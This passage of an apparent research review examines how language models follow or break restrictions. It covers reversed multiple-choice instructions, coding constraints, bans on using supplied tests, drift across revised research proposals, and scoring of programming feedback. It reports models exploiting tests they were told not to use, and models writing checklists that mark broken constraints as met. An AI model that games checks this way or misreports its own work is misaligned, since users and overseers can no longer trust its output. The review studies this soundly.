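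Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a better-controlled test. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models the same multiple-choice questions twice, asking once for the correct option and once for an incorrect one. Among the questions a model got right the first time, they counted how often it gave the correct answer again when told not to. On reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) did so 96% of the time, and the largest (27 billion) 4% of the time. On one set of science questions, the rate fell from 80% to 0.5%.

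The small model could clearly answer the questions correctly, so its errors look like habit or a failure to understand an unusual request. The large model had the same kind of training, yet it could reverse the habit almost every time. It did so without writing out any reasoning, since the researchers only read off which of the four letters it gave the highest probability. But the larger model did worse on one set of arithmetic problems, where the models were told to give twice the answer. The 27-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

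A model can therefore follow a restriction that goes against a trained habit, at least when the restriction is short and clear and the answer is one letter. This is harder in feedback of several paragraphs, because the model has to avoid the habit in every sentence.

### Does thinking help?

Zhang and colleagues argue that working text lets a model interpret an unusual instruction, plan around it and check a draft. Qwen3-235B's results fit this, with overall scores of 54.2 with thinking and 40.3 without. But the paper lists these as two versions of the model, so different training may explain some of the gap. The version with thinking also did worse on two of the types in the table. It scored only 5.9 on flawed questions, where the right response is to object that none of the options is correct.

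Thinking can make models slightly worse at following ordinary instructions. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switched thinking on and off in five Qwen3 models without changing anything else. With thinking on, the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. The net change was small because prompts moved in both directions, with 10% to 20% switching from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Thinking helped with requirements that involve counting or coordinating the whole response. It hurt with requirements for exact local form, where one stray punctuation mark means failure.

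Senthil Kumar defined these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which makes the split less convincing. But the same split then appeared in four Hunyuan models from Tencent, even though thinking raised the overall score of three of them. A restriction to process feedback probably belongs with the planning requirements, since the model has to decide what else to write about. If so, current reasoning models should follow this restriction better than the models of 2024 did, though nobody seems to have tested this.

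### Rules that agree with a model's defaults

Reversed instructions are deliberately strange. Programmers' everyday rules are a more natural comparison, because some of them require what a model would have done anyway.

Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave models 12 programming tasks with six constraints each. Before the experiment, Tang marked two of the six as going against the model's likely default. One such constraint ruled out a standard Python tool for queues. In 247 complete runs of design, coding and review, models met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of those that opposed a default, a difference of 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 11.8).

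Most of that difference comes from two web-page tasks that required CSS Modules, which keep a page's styling in a separate file. These tasks account for 36 of the 47 failures. The models wrote the styling directly into the code in 17 of 21 runs of one task and 19 of 21 runs of the other.

In the first of these tasks, the prompt also required a single output file, which CSS Modules don't allow. Tang attributes five failures to this conflict and the other 17 to habit, but that makes 22 failures, one more than the number of runs. The conflict was also in the prompt for every run, and no run broke the rule on output format. The models may well have given up one requirement to meet the other. If so, many of these failures are weak evidence of habit.

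A follow-up experiment used Python instead of web styling and gave one Claude Opus model eight new prohibitions on common tools and features. The model obeyed seven of them in all nine runs, including bans on Python's standard logging module and its usual tool for handling file paths. It broke the eighth, a ban on the `urllib` library, in every run. A restriction evidently doesn't fail just because it opposes a default. The seven successes may resemble the Taboo results in that the model had easy substitutes. A programmer who can't use the logging module, for example, can print the messages.

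Tang also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", and that replacing a ban with explicit steps for the permitted alternative might improve compliance. Tang acknowledges not testing the second idea directly, and the experiment did not isolate the first either. It compared long, short and heavily abbreviated versions of the same constraints. Average compliance was between 96.3% and 97.2% for all three, so the length and format of the constraints made no detectable difference.

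*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. The benchmark covers 256 rules of the kind found in software projects. To find out which rules go against what models do by default, the researchers ran the tasks with the rule left out and recorded what nine models did. Where those records were inconclusive, they relied on earlier labels.

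All 12 models did worse on the rules that opposed a default. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all the rules but 78.6% of the opposing ones. The average gap was 5.8 points, which understates the difference because the overall figure includes the opposing rules. These made up about 52% of the verdicts, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is roughly 5.8 / 0.48, or 12 points. An LLM judge contributed to most of the verdicts. For rules scored only by a program, the gap between all rules and opposing rules was larger, at 13.1 points, though those rules were also of different kinds.

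Some of this gap would appear even if a model's habits never made a rule harder to follow. A model that overlooks a rule will usually do what it does by default, so it passes by accident when the rule agrees with the default and fails when the rule opposes it. For example, a model that overlooked 12% of its rules at random and followed the rest would score 100% on rules that agree with its defaults and 88% on rules that oppose them.

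Random oversight can't fully explain these failures. Largely the same rules were hard for all 12 models, with an average correlation of 0.80 between each model's results and the group's. In Tang's follow-up, the model obeyed each prohibition either every time or never. But many models would also break a rule that is easy to overlook, so these results don't show whether a habit overrides a rule the model has registered or takes over when the model misses the rule. Oversight is a less likely explanation in the experiment with reversed multiple-choice questions, because the instruction was the first line of a short prompt.

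Huang and colleagues also provide rough evidence against the general claim that prohibitions are especially hard for models to follow. Models failed to follow rules that forbid an action or set an upper limit 20.8% of the time, compared with 23.8% for rules that require an action or set a minimum. The two groups contained different rules, so the figures don't show how rewording a given rule would affect it.

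Their labels describe what most models do, but an individual model may have other habits. To account for this, *ReFormBench* (2026) first lets each model answer a question without format instructions, then asks it to correct the formatting it chose. The same method would give the programming-process study the baseline it lacked.

### Tests the model was told not to use

When a restriction makes the task itself harder, a model that obeys it does worse. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested a case where the forbidden material would have helped a great deal. They gave five small or medium-sized models 148 hard Python tasks from a public benchmark, with 854 unit tests in total. Each model wrote five solutions to every task under each of five conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

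| Tests in the prompt | GPT-5 nano | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | OpenCoder 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 23.6 | 24.3 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| About half | 39.5 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 29.7 | 29.1 |
| About half, with a ban on using them | 37.8 | 39.9 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 27.0 |
| All | 49.2 | 54.7 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
| All, with a ban on using them | 52.4 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 37.8 |

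On average, the models solved 21% of tasks without tests, 46% with all the tests, and 47% with all the tests and an instruction not to use them. If the instruction had worked, the last figure should have been close to 21%. The models also gained less from half the tests than from all of them, which is to be expected if the gains came from the information in the tests.

The researchers found more direct signs of the tests' influence in the programs. One task asks for code that reads "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, every model wrote code that took a local file as an ordinary path. With the tests, the models wrote code for an address beginning with `file://`, which the tests used but the description didn't call for. In another task, the models produced the exact error message that the tests checked for. Ben Sghaier and colleagues read the code for more than 30 tasks and often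 found such adjustments even under the ban. They had picked tasks where the measurements differed most between conditions, so their reading doesn't show how common the adjustments were overall.

The ban changed Phi-4's code. When Phi-4 had all the tests, its programs differed from those it wrote without tests by about 39 added or deleted lines with no ban, and about 15 with the ban. The researchers take this sensitivity as a sign of better instruction-following. Yet Phi-4 solved slightly more tasks under the ban, so whatever it left out was not what it had learned from the tests. Without the ban, the tests had made its programs much longer but hardly changed the number of non-comment lines, so much of the difference may have been comments. GPT-5 nano's code did not change significantly.

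Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the results to a conflict between the prompt's instruction and pre-training, which they say teaches models to exploit every available signal. But pre-training rewards predicting text accurately, which is not the same as passing tests. A simpler explanation is that the model computes each token from everything in the prompt and has no reliable way to work as though part of it were missing. A programmer who had read the tests would have a similar problem. To obey strictly, they would have to work out what they would have guessed about the file format without the tests, then use that guess even though they knew it was wrong.

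The wording was also ambiguous. The sentence before the ban said the tests "will be used to evaluate your code", which strongly suggests that the user wanted code that passes them. A model could read "You must NOT use them to write your code" as a ban on copying from the tests, and the paper gives preventing trivial copying as the reason for the instruction. Under that reading, a program that merely expects the right kind of file address might comply.

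The results therefore show that a ban on using information can fail completely, but they don't show that the models disobeyed in order to succeed. They also don't apply well to process feedback, where the code may influence the model's advice and the model has to read it to work out how the student proceeded. The model only has to avoid writing about the code, which it can do even though it couldn't forget a test it had seen.

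### Does training reward unrequested criticism?

If models told to discuss the process criticize the code out of habit, training must have encouraged them to criticize work without being asked. There appears to be no direct evidence of this. The ideal evidence would be a count of how often human raters chose a response that added suggestions for improvement over one that kept to the question.

The closest evidence is a study of a reward model, which developers train to predict people's choices. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks the model's internal activity into features and examines which ones raise the score. One of them responds to guidance, encouragement and informative support, and another to general advice and practical recommendations. A reward for advice might well teach a model to offer it unasked. But the texts that activate the first feature include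 friendly offers of further help, and neither feature's description mentions finding fault.

Anthropic has written that it wants Claude to point out other bugs while fixing one, which is close to unrequested criticism. That statement doesn't show what the training rewarded, and it dates from 2026, two years after the programming-process study.

Two parts of Inverse IFEval are relevant here, and neither suggests that models have an overwhelming tendency to correct people. One part consists of flawed questions, and a model scores well by pointing out the flaw without being asked. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. Models did worse on this type of question than on any other, and five of the eight that the paper examines in detail scored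 below 30.

The other part uses passages with false statements. In one example, the passage credits H.G. Wells with *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model is asked who wrote it according to the passage and told "Do not correct any information." This is quite close to telling a model to leave a student's code alone. Those eight models all scored above 65 on this type, and Claude Opus 4 with thinking scored 85. The type also includes other kinds of question, so the scores don't show exactly how often models obey the ban on corrections. A model also has much less room to add a correction in a one-line answer about a novel than in a page of feedback.

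The claim that trained habits lead models to criticize the product is therefore an inference. It is plausible, because raters who ask about code probably like to hear about bugs. But the tendency could equally come from pre-training, since people who post code online usually get comments on it. Comparing versions of one model from before and after preference training would help separate the two explanations. If the later version commented on the code much more often when given the same snapshots, the reward would be the likely cause.

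### Disobedience or a judgement about intent

Some of these instructions call for things few people want, such as ten answers of which exactly five are right. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their instructions are useful in practice, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. Ben Sghaier and colleagues likewise say that supplying tests and forbidding their use isn't meant to be a realistic way of working. A model that departs from such an instruction may have reasonably inferred that the person wanted something else.

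Inverse IFEval requires this kind of judgement in one type of task and penalizes it in others. On the flawed questions, a model that picks one of the four options follows the required format but fails. In one response, Claude Opus 4 worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose 45 anyway. On the tasks that require deliberately wrong answers, a model passes only if it follows the instruction. Claude Opus 4 scored 90.3 on these tasks and 29.6 on the flawed questions, while gpt-oss-120b scored 32.6 and 65.9. The overall score averages the two, so it is a poor measure of how readily a model sets an instruction aside.

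Tang's `urllib` failures are also hard to call disobedience. The constraint banned the library and told the model to fetch pages with a socket, a lower-level tool. The model did so, but it used one `urllib` function to split the web address into its parts. Tang notes that banning a whole library is broader, and easier to get wrong, than banning the part that fetches pages. A reviewer who cared about how the program connects to the internet would probably have accepted the code.

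Judgement about intent can't explain everything, however. Larger models should be better at working out what a person wants, so if models gave correct answers to reversed questions because they thought the request was a mistake, the larger ones should have done so at least as often. Farajidizaji and Raina found that they did so less often. Zhang and colleagues let five models answer each question in their benchmark 32 times and kept the best attempt, and four of the five scored close to 90 or higher. A model with a settled view of what the user meant would presumably act on it more consistently, although taking the best of 32 attempts also rewards luck.

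Researchers could help tell the two explanations apart by adding a reason for the restriction, such as "We are checking whether the task description is clear enough without the tests" or "Another teacher will review the code". If models break restrictions because the restrictions seem pointless, a good reason should improve compliance. It should make less difference if the cause is habit, and almost none if the model can't ignore the forbidden information.

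The reason for limiting feedback to the process is easy to guess, and the companies' own standards ask models to respect a harmless restriction even when nobody explains it. A model might be right to break the restriction for something serious, such as a program that would delete the student's files, but a short warning would be enough, and this exception doesn't cover remarks about variable names. The explanation from intent best fits the final prompt in the programming-process study. That prompt never prohibited comments on the code, so a model could make them without having any special habit of criticism.

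## Research proposals revised over several turns

Most of the experiments described so far judge a model on one answer. People often ask for a better answer, and a model that kept to a restriction at first may break it a few turns later. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tests this with DriftBench, a benchmark in which a model designs a scientific study from a written brief and then revises the design at the user's request.

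### The briefs and the four conditions

The 38 briefs cover 24 fields, from astrophysics to urban planning. Each states an objective, five to eight hard constraints, and three to five "banned moves". In one, the objective is to study whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts how severe their measles outbreaks will be. The study must control for household income, among other things, and leave out counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. The banned moves include extending the study to COVID-19 or influenza vaccines.

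That last ban is a scope restriction, but most of the hard constraints are requirements or numerical limits. The main score covers only the hard constraints, and the paper gives no separate violation rate for the banned moves.

The system prompt instructs the model to prefer the simplest design that meets the objective, to refuse any later refinement that would violate a hard constraint, and to end every answer with a checklist of the constraints.

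Each brief goes through four conditions:

- **Single answer:** the model writes its final proposal straight away.
- **Neutral:** the model proposes an idea, the user replies "Continue." four times, and the model then writes the final proposal.
- **Pressure:** in place of "Continue.", the user asks for a more novel and publishable design, a clearer mechanism, one more component, and a tighter causal story.
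- **Pressure with checkpoints:** the user makes the same requests, but after the second and fourth turns the model has to stop and go back over the brief.

Comparing the single answer with the pressure condition shows the total effect of the revisions. The neutral and pressure conditions have the same number of turns, so a difference between them comes from what the user asks for, not the length of the exchange. The checkpoints test whether returning to the brief undoes the damage. Kruthof acknowledges that "Continue." is an imperfect control because it also invites the model to elaborate.

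Seven models from five companies worked through every brief twice in each condition. Twelve runs failed, leaving 2,116. Newer models have since overtaken all seven.

### Reciting a rule while breaking it

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof's software copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to reproduce the objective, the hard constraints and the banned moves word for word. The model's reply to this restatement probe never went back into the main conversation, so it could not serve as a reminder.

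An LLM judge then scored the final proposal from 0 to 4 for adherence to the hard constraints. A 4 means the proposal clearly respects all of them, a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and a 2 or lower means it clearly violates at least one. The "knows but violates" rate is the share of pressure runs in which the proposal scored below 4 and the model got at least 80% of the items right in its last restatement.

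Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements initially failed the recall condition, but only because a length limit cut them off. When Kruthof repeated them with a higher limit, every pressure run passed, so the rate is the share of pressure runs that scored below 4.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the same proposals. The table shows the percentage that scored below 4. The figures for single answers are estimates, calculated from the paper's average scores and its shares of low scores.

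| Model | Single answer, Opus as judge | Pressure, Opus as judge | Single answer, GPT-5.4 as judge | Pressure, GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 7.9 | 42 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 15.8 | 58 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 25.0 | 60 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 55.4 | 84 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 75.0 | 86 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38 | 76.3 | 84 | 96.1 |
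| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 93.4 | 92 | 96.1 |

The knows-but-violates rate ranges from 7.9% to 93.4% with one judge and from 42.1% to 98.7% with the other. GPT-5.4 was the stricter judge, scoring the same proposals about half a point lower on average. Most proposals scored 3 or 4, just below or just above the threshold, so a half-point difference can change the rate a lot.

The judges agreed much more closely on the effect of pressure. Opus's average score fell from 3.77 for single answers to 3.45 under pressure, and GPT-5.4's fell from 3.24 to 2.90. The finding that pressure lowers adherence is therefore better supported than any particular rate.

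A high rate alone doesn't show that pressure had much effect. With GPT-5.4 as judge, Llama's rate of 96.1% is only about four points above its rate for single answers. GPT-5.4's own proposals scored below 4 about as often with no revision, whichever model judged them. The effect is clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate rises from about 13% to 75% with Opus as judge.

The rate can be misleading without a baseline. In a small pilot with programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored below 4 in 16 of 20 pressure runs, close to its rate on research proposals. But it also scored below 4 in 19 of 20 single answers, so there was no sign that pressure had made it worse.

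The neutral condition helps to show what caused the decline. In the original scoring, 33% of single answers fell below 4, compared with 31% of proposals after "Continue." and 53% after requests for improvement. In conversations this short, extra turns alone did not measurably lower scores.

In that scoring, GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus, which is more lenient, judged the other models, so that no model would score its own answers. As a result, the first version of the paper named Sonnet as the worst model, at 99%. Kruthof later had both judges score all seven models and withdrew the claim, because Opus ranked Llama last while GPT-5.4 ranked Sonnet last.

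### How serious the violations were

The paper's worked example is a Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite run on the measles brief. In its first reply, the model gave the minimum county population as 1,000 instead of 10,000. It repeated the error in every later checklist, each time marking the constraint as met. But when probed for the constraints after the fifth turn, it gave the correct figure.

This run counts as knows-but-violates, but it is an odd example of drift under pressure because the model made the mistake before the user had asked for any improvement. The restatements after the second and fourth turns also gave the figure as 1,000. It seems more likely that the model kept copying an early slip than that it abandoned the constraint under pressure. The judge treated the violation as ambiguous and scored the proposal 3, though a second check, which assessed each constraint separately, marked this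 one as violated.

Both judges rated most of the flagged proposals as mild cases. Among the knows-but-violates runs under pressure, Opus gave 91% a score of 3 and GPT-5.4 gave 67% a 3. Clear violations became more common under pressure. The share of proposals scoring 2 or lower rose from 0.6% to 4.3% with Opus as judge and from 3.6% to 26.6% with GPT-5.4. The stricter judge's scores therefore show a large effect, mainly in how badly proposals broke the brief.

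Human raters judged the proposals more harshly than Opus did. Four volunteers, one of them Kruthof, read 109 of the proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Three people labelled each constraint as satisfied, stretched or violated, and the median of their labels counted. At least one constraint was violated in 2 of 26 single answers (7.7%) and 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure (36.6%). The raters also marked slightly more constraints as violated than as stretched, so the conclusion that most cases were mild depends on trusting the LLM judges.

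The groups are small, and the raters varied widely. One rater found 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals, while another found 86 in the other set. Still, the raters did not know each proposal's condition, so strictness alone can't easily explain a rise from about one proposal in 13 to more than one in three.

The original judge gave a score of 2 or lower to only five of the 30 proposals in which the human raters saw a violation, a sensitivity of 16.7%. It cleared 77 of the 79 others, a specificity of 97.5%. A count of clear violations based on this judge would therefore be much too low unless corrected for the judge's errors. Neither percentage directly measures errors in the knows-but-violates rate, because that rate also counts scores of 3.

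One reason for the misses may be that the judge read the model's closing checklist, which Kruthof had removed from the versions the raters saw. Those checklists were almost always favourable. In the pressure and checkpoint runs of the five commercial models, a judge found 282 cases of a stretched or violated constraint. The model's final checklist included the constraint in 229 of these cases, marking it as met in 223 and as broken in none.

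"Knows but violates" is therefore a slightly misleading name. The models could recite the rule, but nothing in their answers suggests that they recognized the breach. Some of the checklists may have been right. When Opus reread 50 of the 282 cases without seeing the earlier verdicts, it found a real departure in only six and none in 19, and it could not tell in the other 25. Many of the unclear cases were claims that the text gave no way to check, such as a statement, without a cost breakdown, that the study stays within budget.

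### Forgetting the brief or failing to apply it

In DriftBench, the models still had access to the constraints that disappeared over several turns, so simply losing track of them doesn't seem to explain the drift. The brief stayed in the conversation throughout, and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the text the model could take in at once. The models could also reproduce the constraints almost perfectly just before writing the final proposal.

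But as Kruthof points out, this doesn't test memory. A person with the brief open on the desk could copy it out perfectly even if they hadn't looked at it while writing the proposal. The model may have given the constraints too little weight while drafting, then retrieved them easily when asked for them directly.

An earlier study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), supports an explanation of this kind. It found that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. The researchers attributed this partly to attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to the original instructions as the conversation grows. The restatement probe can't rule out attention decay, because asking the model about the brief draws its attention back to it.

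The timing of the decline is better evidence. Opus scored two models' proposals after every turn. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share scoring below 4 rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second and 87% after the fifth. Most of the increase came with the first request for improvement, when the conversation was still very short. There was no such jump when the prompt was "Continue." instead. Gradual decay should have produced a slower decline, and some decline with "Continue." too. Scores for the other model, GPT-5.4, held steady in both conditions.

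The checkpoint results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. If the models had merely lost sight of the brief, going back over it should have solved the problem. The rate fell for Qwen, from 55.4% to 36.0%, but barely moved for Llama (93.4% to 92.1%) and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Sonnet it fell from 98.7% to 86.8%. Many of Sonnet's final proposals hit a length limit, and among the complete ones the rate fell from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20. The reminders evidently helped some models, so losing sight of the brief may explain part of the problem in those models.

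In a further test on four of the models, a second model read each draft and named any constraint it considered broken. Only Flash-Lite clearly improved, from 76% to 50%. The others mostly still scored below 4 even after a specific warning, which is hard to explain by forgetting.

Researchers also use the word "forgetting" differently. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) uses a separate benchmark, also called DRIFT-BENCH, to track a model's commitments while it solves problems with several constraints. After the models received feedback on contradictions, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were answers that broke an earlier commitment even though the record of commitments was still consistent. Kawada calls this forgetting. Kruthof describes a very similar pattern and says that forgetting can't explain it. They disagree partly about whether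 a rule counts as forgotten when the system still has it on record but the answer ignores it.

A competing goal seems a more likely cause in DriftBench. The user asks for novelty and extra components, while the brief specifies a cheap, simple study. Models may give too much weight to the latest request, or favour what looks impressive. Kruthof argues that if models were just deferring to the latest turn, they would all have complied equally. This argument is weak, because some models may be more deferential than others.

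However, a model could usually give the user something more elaborate without breaking the brief's constraints. Under pressure, every model produced more complicated designs, but GPT-5.4's adherence scores hardly changed.

### Longer conversations

DriftBench stops at six turns, so it can't show what happens when an instruction is dozens of messages old. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. The user gave a rule in the first turn, such as a ban on pronouns, then asked everyday questions without pressing the model to improve anything. Compliance with a single rule fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by no more than 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

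When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, compliance returned to about its original level before falling again. A long conversation therefore doesn't make a model generally incapable of following instructions. Compliance seems to depend on how far back the instruction is, or how many answers have accumulated since. This result fits attention decay better than the DriftBench results do. The two findings are compatible, because requests for improvement can weaken compliance within two turns, while distance alone can weaken it over the course of 50.

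In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that one model followed some rules less often as long debugging sessions went on, but kept following others. Its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while it always included a required reference number and mostly kept to a ban on the word "however". Bullet points are a strong habit in technical answers, so the model may have been returning to its defaults. *Persistent Personas?* (2026) reports something similar for models told to play a character. Over long dialogues, the character faded and the answers became more like those of the same model with no character assigned.

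These rules concern form and style. Canaverde and colleagues left out constraints on content, partly because few of them apply to every question in a varied conversation. No study from 2026 seems to ban a subject and follow the ban through a long conversation, but a few come close.

*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) restricts questions to a period of time. Models answered well when each question restated the period, but much less accurately when they had to carry it over from an earlier turn. This is a restriction on content, but the model has to infer that it still applies, whereas a teacher's ban would be explicit.

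In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 490 simulated conversations, including a type they call scope creep, in which the user's demands keep growing. In one, a beginner wants a spreadsheet to track stock, then asks for barcode scanning, links to a payment system, synchronization between shops and demand forecasts, and finally for a schedule to build it all within a couple of months. The right answer is to say that this has become a large software project and the schedule is unrealistic. The model in the example noticed how complicated the plan had become but wrote a schedule anyway.

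On average, the models passed 25% of the scope-creep conversations, and the best, Kimi-K3, passed 44%. All nine passed between 87% and 96% of the conversations that only required tracking several changing requirements. Many failures disappeared when Chen and colleagues put all the user's facts and requests into one prompt. So the models could often detect the problem when it was presented all at once, but went along with it when it was introduced gradually.

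In this benchmark, "scope" means the size of a project, and the user never forbids a subject. The benchmark also relies on its designers' judgement about when a model should push back. Even so, it shows the same kind of failure as DriftBench in a more natural setting, where each request is reasonable on its own but the requests together are not.

GiveCare's *Slow Drift of Support*, a summary of work by Cheng and colleagues, reports that chatbots in simulated mental-health conversations first overstepped a boundary after 9.21 turns on average, for example by promising that there was no risk. When the simulated patients adapted their questions to probe for weaknesses, the average fell to 4.64 turns. These boundaries come from standards of good care, not from a user's choice of subject.

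*Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (2026) is the closest study to teaching. It deals with tutors that should ask questions but reveal the answer or abandon their guidance under pressure from the student. To create examples, the researchers had a model write dialogues in which the tutor fails at a chosen turn. These dialogues are useful for studying what a collapse looks like, but they can't show how often real tutors give in.

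### A student who asks for more

A student who has read feedback on working habits may reply "Anything else?" or "Can you make this more useful?" If the model has no more advice on the process, the code is the obvious next subject. This is a reasonable worry because, in DriftBench, several models departed from a brief they could still restate after equally ordinary requests. But Kruthof studied research designs, and nobody has shown that the same happens with feedback.

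Pressure over several turns cannot explain the original finding about programming feedback either. Edwards and colleagues collected a single reply to each prompt, so the models strayed into discussing the code without a follow-up message.

The models in DriftBench broke prohibitions less than any other type of constraint. When the models were under pressure, judges found prohibitions stretched or violated in 3.6% of checks, compared with 25.7% for limits on resources such as money. The exact figures are uncertain because an LLM sorted the constraints into types and only seven were resource limits. The difference makes sense because adding a component to a study costs money, so the user's requests pushed directly against the budget, while few of them would have required anything the brief prohibited. A request for more advice would push directly against a ban on discussing the code, so a teacher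 who sets such a ban can't count on the lower rate.

Whether the model should keep to the restriction also depends on who is asking. If a teacher sets the restriction in the system prompt and a student asks for more help, the model should keep to it. But if the teacher later asks whether there is anything else worth mentioning, the model could reasonably take this as permission to mention the code. DriftBench avoids this ambiguity by telling the model to refuse any change that conflicts with the brief. An experiment on feedback would need an equally clear rule and a neutral condition in which the user only says "Continue." Otherwise, a rise in comments about the code could come from the extra turns, the pressure, or a fair reading of what the user now wants.

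## How to measure violations

Edwards and colleagues did not count how often their models strayed into the code, but they did propose five scores for feedback on a student's programming process:

- **Hallucination:** does the feedback describe things that aren't there?
- **Process against code:** is it about how the student worked or about the program?
- **Specificity:** does it fit this student, or would it fit almost anyone?
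- **Correctness:** is it right?
- **Utility:** would it help the student?

Only the second score measures whether a model kept to the subject. A rater can give it without reading the student's code, because a comment's wording usually shows what it is about. For example, "You wrote the whole program before running it" is process feedback even if the student ran the program ten times. The comment is then false and should lose marks for correctness.

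Correctness and utility take much longer to score because the rater has to compare one snapshot with another. A rater also has to check the record to spot an invented event, although Edwards and colleagues call hallucination straightforward to measure. LLM judges have the same limitation. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three judges to find claims that a source did not support. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on supported and unsupported claims) was between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Guessing would give 0.50. The cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive one without it.

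### A codebook

Raters need written rules for unclear cases. One workable rule is to classify a comment by what the student would have to do to address it. It is product feedback if the student could address it by editing the current file, and process feedback if they would have to work differently. Praise can be classified by whether it is for the file or for how the student worked.

| Comment | Label | Reason |
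|---|---|---|
| "Run each function before adding the next" | Process | It concerns the order of writing and testing |
| "Remove the unused variable" | Product | One edit would settle it |
| "You rewrote this loop four times without running it" | Process | It mentions code, but the criticism is of how the student worked |
| "In step 6 you added a count that nothing uses" | Product | It mentions a step, but the criticism is of the program |
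| "List the functions you need before you start typing" | Process | It concerns planning |
| "Divide this program into functions" | Product | It concerns the layout of the current program |
| "Good work, keep going" | Neither | It has no definite subject |

Some feedback could reasonably be classed as either process or product feedback, so the codebook needs a ruling that every rater applies. One model in the 2024 study praised a student for organizing code with comments and added, "Keep maintaining this practice." Commenting is a habit, but its purpose is to make the code readable, so the codebook might count this as product feedback.

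A sentence or paragraph can also contain two comments. The remark about the number pyramid retold the student's struggle and then warned against leaving old code in the submission, so it should count as one process comment and one product comment.

Raters should also record whether each comment is a suggestion, a criticism, praise or plain description. With both labels, a researcher can tell which comments violated the prompt as worded, since a ban on suggestions, for example, doesn't cover praise.

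In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) show how much a ruling of this kind can matter. They labelled whether responses in a large training dataset delivered what the user had asked for. Many of the questions had no answer in the text supplied. They counted "not enough information" as compliance if the question listed it as an option, and as noncompliance otherwise. A volunteer with 15 minutes of coaching agreed with Glass on 96.7% of 150 responses. This is good evidence that the rules are clear, but it can't show that they define compliance correctly, since both people used the same rules.

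### Comments or responses

The violation rate depends heavily on whether researchers count comments or whole responses. If each comment has a probability p of being a violation, independently of the others, a response with n comments contains at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a response fails if any of its comments judges the product, and each comment independently has a 20% chance of doing so. Then 83% of eight-comment responses would fail (1 − 0.8⁸). Length alone can make one model look worse than another under this measure. At the same rate per comment, 49% of three-comment responses would fail, compared with 93% of twelve-comment responses.

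A report that every output failed puts only a loose lower limit on the violation rate per comment. If each of the 44 pieces of feedback in the 2024 study contained eight independent comments, the chance that all 44 failed would be very small at a rate of 20% per comment, about one in 20 at 29%, and nearly one in two at 40%.

Comments within a response are not independent. A model that starts reviewing the code will probably continue, so violations may cluster in a few responses. If every response had the same number of comments, and a fifth of the responses were pure code review while the rest were clean, violations would make up 20% of comments and appear in 20% of responses. A formula that assumes independence therefore can't replace counting, and a study should report the share of comments that are violations, the share of responses that contain one, and the average number of comments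 per response.

Clustering also affects the margin of error. The 44 pieces of feedback came from 15 programs by five students, so they contain much less information than 44 unrelated cases would. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, accounts for this by resampling whole papers to calculate confidence intervals. A study of programming feedback could resample by student, though it would need many more than five.

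### The baseline condition

Researchers can't tell from a count of violations what a restriction achieved unless they also run the task without it. Canaverde and colleagues used this kind of check to choose rules for their benchmark. They had small models answer 100 tasks without being given the rule, and kept the rule only if every judge found that at least 70% of the answers broke it. This removed rules such as "Answer in proper English", which a model would follow anyway.

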